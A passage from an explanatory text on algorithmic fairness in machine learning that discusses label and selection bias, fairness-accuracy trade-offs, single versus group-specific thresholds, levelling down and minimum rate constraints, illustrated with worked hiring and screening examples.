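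Sharma and Deshpande show that for equal opportunity the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient. They also let the noise vary from person to person, up to a limit e, as long as the base rates stay equal. For arbitrary populations, they compare the rule learned from biased records with one that can abstain at a penalty of e per person, and so abstains for anyone whose class probability is between e and 1 − e. If the abstaining rule satisfies equal opportunity among the people it decides about, the two rules agree about those people. This guarantee doesn't cover the people whose class probabilities are closest to 1/2, and a fairness requirement usually changes their decisions first.

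All of these results assume that the best rule for the true labels is already fair. The population in the worked example doesn't meet that assumption exactly. With the corrected labels, its base rates are 60% and 46%, and the best rule accepts 70% of group 1 and 60% of group 0.

Wick, Panda and Tristan, in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested the idea by simulation because real datasets rarely include unbiased labels. They generated some datasets from scratch and made others by adding bias to the COMPAS labels, which they treated as true. They then trained ordinary and fair classifiers on the biased labels and measured their accuracy on both the biased and the true labels. The fairer classifiers were sometimes less accurate on the biased labels, but they were more accurate than the ordinary classifier on the true labels, and their advantage grew with the bias. If the true base rates differed between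 groups, fairness lowered accuracy on the true labels with little label bias and raised it only when the bias was large.

Selection bias was harder to correct. When the training sample had too few positives from the disadvantaged group, two of the fair methods overcompensated and became unfair to the other group. A method that also applied the fairness penalty to people without labels stayed accurate and fair, because the unlabelled sample wasn't skewed. NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2019, and its reviewers were enthusiastic about the idea but dissatisfied with the experiments. *How to be fair?* (2024), a later re-examination, found that reweighting the data corrected selection bias but not label bias, although in Blum and Stangl's theory it can correct either one alone.

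Newer experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) suggest that label bias harms fairness considerably more in practice than a shortage of records does. Even when label bias was fairly weak, a model trained without the disadvantaged group was fairer than one trained with that group's biased records.

*Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the labels are right and the bias is in the features. In its example, the exam scores of positives average 4 in both groups, while those of negatives average 0 in group 1 and 1 in group 0, all with a standard deviation of 1. The score therefore separates positives from negatives less well in group 0. If each group is half positive, the most accurate cutoffs are 2 in group 1 and 2.5 in group 0, with true-positive rates of 97.7% and 93.3%. Lowering group 0's cutoff to 2 equalises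 the true-positive rates but raises that group's error from 6.7% to 9.1%.

If group 0's negatives also averaged 0, a cutoff of 2 would be best for both groups, and equal opportunity would not reduce accuracy. Dutta and colleagues prove that such an ideal population always exists, and conclude that analysts should measure accuracy against ideal data. The proof only weakly supports that advice, because its existence doesn't show that the world resembles it and, as they acknowledge, the ideal population is not unique. An analyst who picks an ideal population because the fair rule is optimal there has assumed that fairness doesn't reduce accuracy.

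Their practical suggestion to collect another feature for group 0 is stronger. Whenever the feature adds information about the label, it helps separate the group's positives from its negatives. In the example, a second score that averages one point higher for positives would lower group 0's minimum error from 6.7% to 5.7%.

### One threshold or two

Even with perfect labels, error may be the wrong measure of loss, because it treats a wasted interview and a missed good applicant as equally bad. If the employer thinks a missed applicant is nearly twice as bad, the cost c of a false positive is 0.35, and it should accept everyone with a class probability above 0.35. This includes group 0's 0.4 band, so the disparity is 0.10 even without a fairness requirement, and the 3.2 points are not a cost of fairness.

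*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), a much-expanded version of the 2018 paper, argues that an institution should work out such costs and then usually apply one threshold to everyone. Its example is diabetes screening. If early treatment is worth 50 times the cost of a test, a person benefits from screening when their risk is above 2%. Given the available features, a 2% threshold for everyone is best for each patient and therefore for each group.

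Group thresholds can make both groups worse off. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group, and the benefit of screening a person is 50 × risk − 1, in units of the cost of one test:

| People | Risk | Benefit per person screened | One threshold | Equal screening rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, 400 | 4% | 1 | screen | screen |
| Group 1, 200 | 2.4% | 0.2 | screen | don't screen |
| Group 1, 400 | 1% | −0.5 | don't screen | don't screen |
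| Group 0, 200 | 4% | 1 | screen | screen |
| Group 0, 200 | 1.6% | −0.2 | don't screen | screen |
| Group 0, 600 | 1% | −0.5 | don't screen | don't screen |

With one threshold for both groups, the clinic screens 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 0. The best rule with equal rates screens 40% of each. Group 1's total benefit falls from 440 to 400, and group 0's falls from 200 to 160. Nobody gains, and 400 people get a decision that is worse for them.

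The objection also applies to error rates, because a group's rates depend on everyone in it, including people far from the threshold. This problem is called *inframarginality*. If 1,000 people with a risk of 0.1% joined group 0, its screening rate under a single threshold would fall from 20% to 10%, even though the decisions about everyone else stayed the same. Unequal rates are therefore poor evidence that a rule treats similar people differently. A 2019 Idaho bill that never passed would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups.

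Corbett-Davies and colleagues extend their criticism to approximate constraints, so it applies to the whole frontier, not only its zero-disparity end. They don't object to using group membership to estimate risk. Women are less likely to commit a violent crime than men with similar records, and Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for women and men to avoid overestimating women's risk.

One reply is that the loss falls on different people in different settings. An unnecessary test burdens the patient, whereas an applicant from group 0's 0.4 band gains an interview and the employer bears the loss from any mistake. Group thresholds in hiring and lending thus help some people at the expense of others, which may be what the institution intends. The diabetes example has no such conflict.

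Corbett-Davies and colleagues separately analyze settings with competing goals, such as a college that wants both well-prepared students and a diverse class. They show that several fairness criteria would give the college less of both than it could have had. If only error and the chosen disparity matter, this can't happen to a rule on the frontier, because no other rule is better on both. It can happen if the institution also cares about something else, such as the number of people it accepts from group 0. For example, exact parity lowered both accuracy and group 0's acceptance rate for the employer that couldn't see group membership.

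Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that using the same threshold for every group isn't always right. A bank might improve the long-run distribution of wealth by using different standards for different groups, and a diverse student body may benefit all students. But they think institutions should set group standards to serve such goals directly rather than to satisfy a parity formula.

A single threshold is also only as fair as the risk estimates it is applied to. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a bank that bases its estimates on neighbourhood alone and ignores income and credit history. The estimates can be accurate on average in every neighbourhood, yet the bank refuses loans to creditworthy people from minority areas. Before choosing one threshold over two, an institution should check that its features are about equally informative for both groups and that its labels are sound.

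### Levelling down

Equal rates can come from raising one group's rate or lowering the other's. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) uses the term *levelling down* for making a group worse off only to close a gap, without benefiting any other group. The paper describes a cancer-screening system that misses more future cancers among Black patients than among white patients. Flagging more Black patients finds more of these cancers but also causes some false alarms. Flagging fewer white patients can close any remaining gap, but it helps no Black patient and leaves more cancers undetected.

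The most accurate fair rule often levels down. Under demographic parity, a positive λ raises the favoured group's threshold above 1/2, and people in that group with class probabilities between 1/2 and the new threshold are no longer selected. If class probabilities vary continuously, such people exist at every positive λ, so even the mildest penalty causes some levelling down. The effect is larger when the favoured group is small, because the same λ raises a small group's threshold further.

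In the worked example, no one is close to 1/2, so the employer starts by accepting people from group 0. Below a disparity of 0.10, it levels down, refusing 60 people from group 1 and accepting nobody new. It could reach exact parity without those refusals by accepting 40 people from group 0's 0.1 band, but the error would then be 28.4% instead of 26.4%.

Group 1's loss isn't pointless when the number of places is fixed. If the employer must interview exactly 500 people, each place that group 1 loses goes to somebody in group 0.

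Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory examples of two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They allowed deeper decision trees in Fairlearn so that the model could tell the groups apart. In both toolkits, the methods narrowed the gap between groups by raising the worse-off group's rate and lowering the better-off group's rate. Users can easily miss this because the standard reports show only the gap, so an institution should ask for each group's rate before and after the change.

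A rule that can't distinguish the groups well may lower both groups' rates, which is worse than levelling down. The group-blind employer's rule did this. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite a review in which most fairness methods for computer vision lowered average recall in every group.

They propose *minimum rate constraints*, which require each group's rate to reach a floor. The algebra of the multiplier shows why this prevents levelling down. If q_a is group a's acceptance rate and m is the floor, the penalty is μ_a × (m − q_a) with μ_a at least zero, and the best rule accepts a person when

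η > 1/2 − μ_a/(2p_a)

Under a floor, no group's threshold can rise above 1/2. With a floor of 60%, the employer accepts all of group 0's 0.4 band, leaves group 1 at 70%, and has an error of 25.2%. With a floor of 70%, it reaches parity with an error of 28.4%. But a floor doesn't limit the gap between groups, and someone still has to choose the floor. For the cancer example, Mittelstadt and colleagues say there is no objective point at which the extra false alarms become too many.

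### Choosing a point on the frontier

The mathematics also doesn't determine λ, which sets how much error one unit of disparity is worth. The frontier only shows the loss in accuracy for each choice of λ.

A legal or regulatory limit on disparity, such as the four-fifths rule, takes the choice away from the institution and is easy for an outsider to check. But the same limit implies very different trade-offs between error and disparity. At a limit of 0.05, error rises by 0.12 per unit reduction in disparity for the employer that sees group membership and by 1.28 for the one that doesn't. A regulator who would reject the second trade-off if it were stated openly has a reason to look at the frontier before setting the limit.

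An institution can instead choose λ and accept whatever disparity results. If two departments of equal size use the same λ, no other way of dividing the reduction between them would remove the same total disparity with fewer mistakes. Dividing λ by a group's share gives the limit on extra expected mistakes for each person in that group whose decision changes. At λ = 0.10, the limit for group 0 is 0.10/0.4 = 0.25. Accepting people in its 0.4 band adds 0.2 each, so the employer accepts them. The limit for group 1 is 0.10/0.6 = 0.17. Rejecting people in its 0.6 band would also add 0.2 each, so the employer keeps accepting them, which leaves a disparity of 0.10.

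A fairness penalty can produce abrupt results, because at 0.079 the same employer would change nothing and leave a disparity of 0.50. Any bias in the labels also affects the employer's decision. If managers misjudged a third of the good performers in the 0.4 band, an employer with a penalty of 0.05 would refuse the whole band to avoid a loss that doesn't exist.

A third option is to look for a bend in the frontier and stop where further reductions in disparity start to lose much more accuracy. For the group-blind employer, the accuracy lost per unit of disparity removed jumps from 0 to 1.28 at a disparity of 0.10. Anyone whose λ is between those values would choose that point, so people who value equality very differently can still agree on the decision. The group-aware employer's frontier bends at the same disparity, but the rate rises only from 0.08 to 0.12, so a much narrower range of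 λ leads to the same choice.

Many frontiers have no elbow. In the smooth population whose cost of fairness was 0.2 × (0.25 − δ)², the accuracy lost per unit reduction in disparity rises steadily as δ falls, and any apparent elbow in a plot comes from the scale of the axes. In such cases the institution has to choose a fairness penalty or a disparity limit and justify it.
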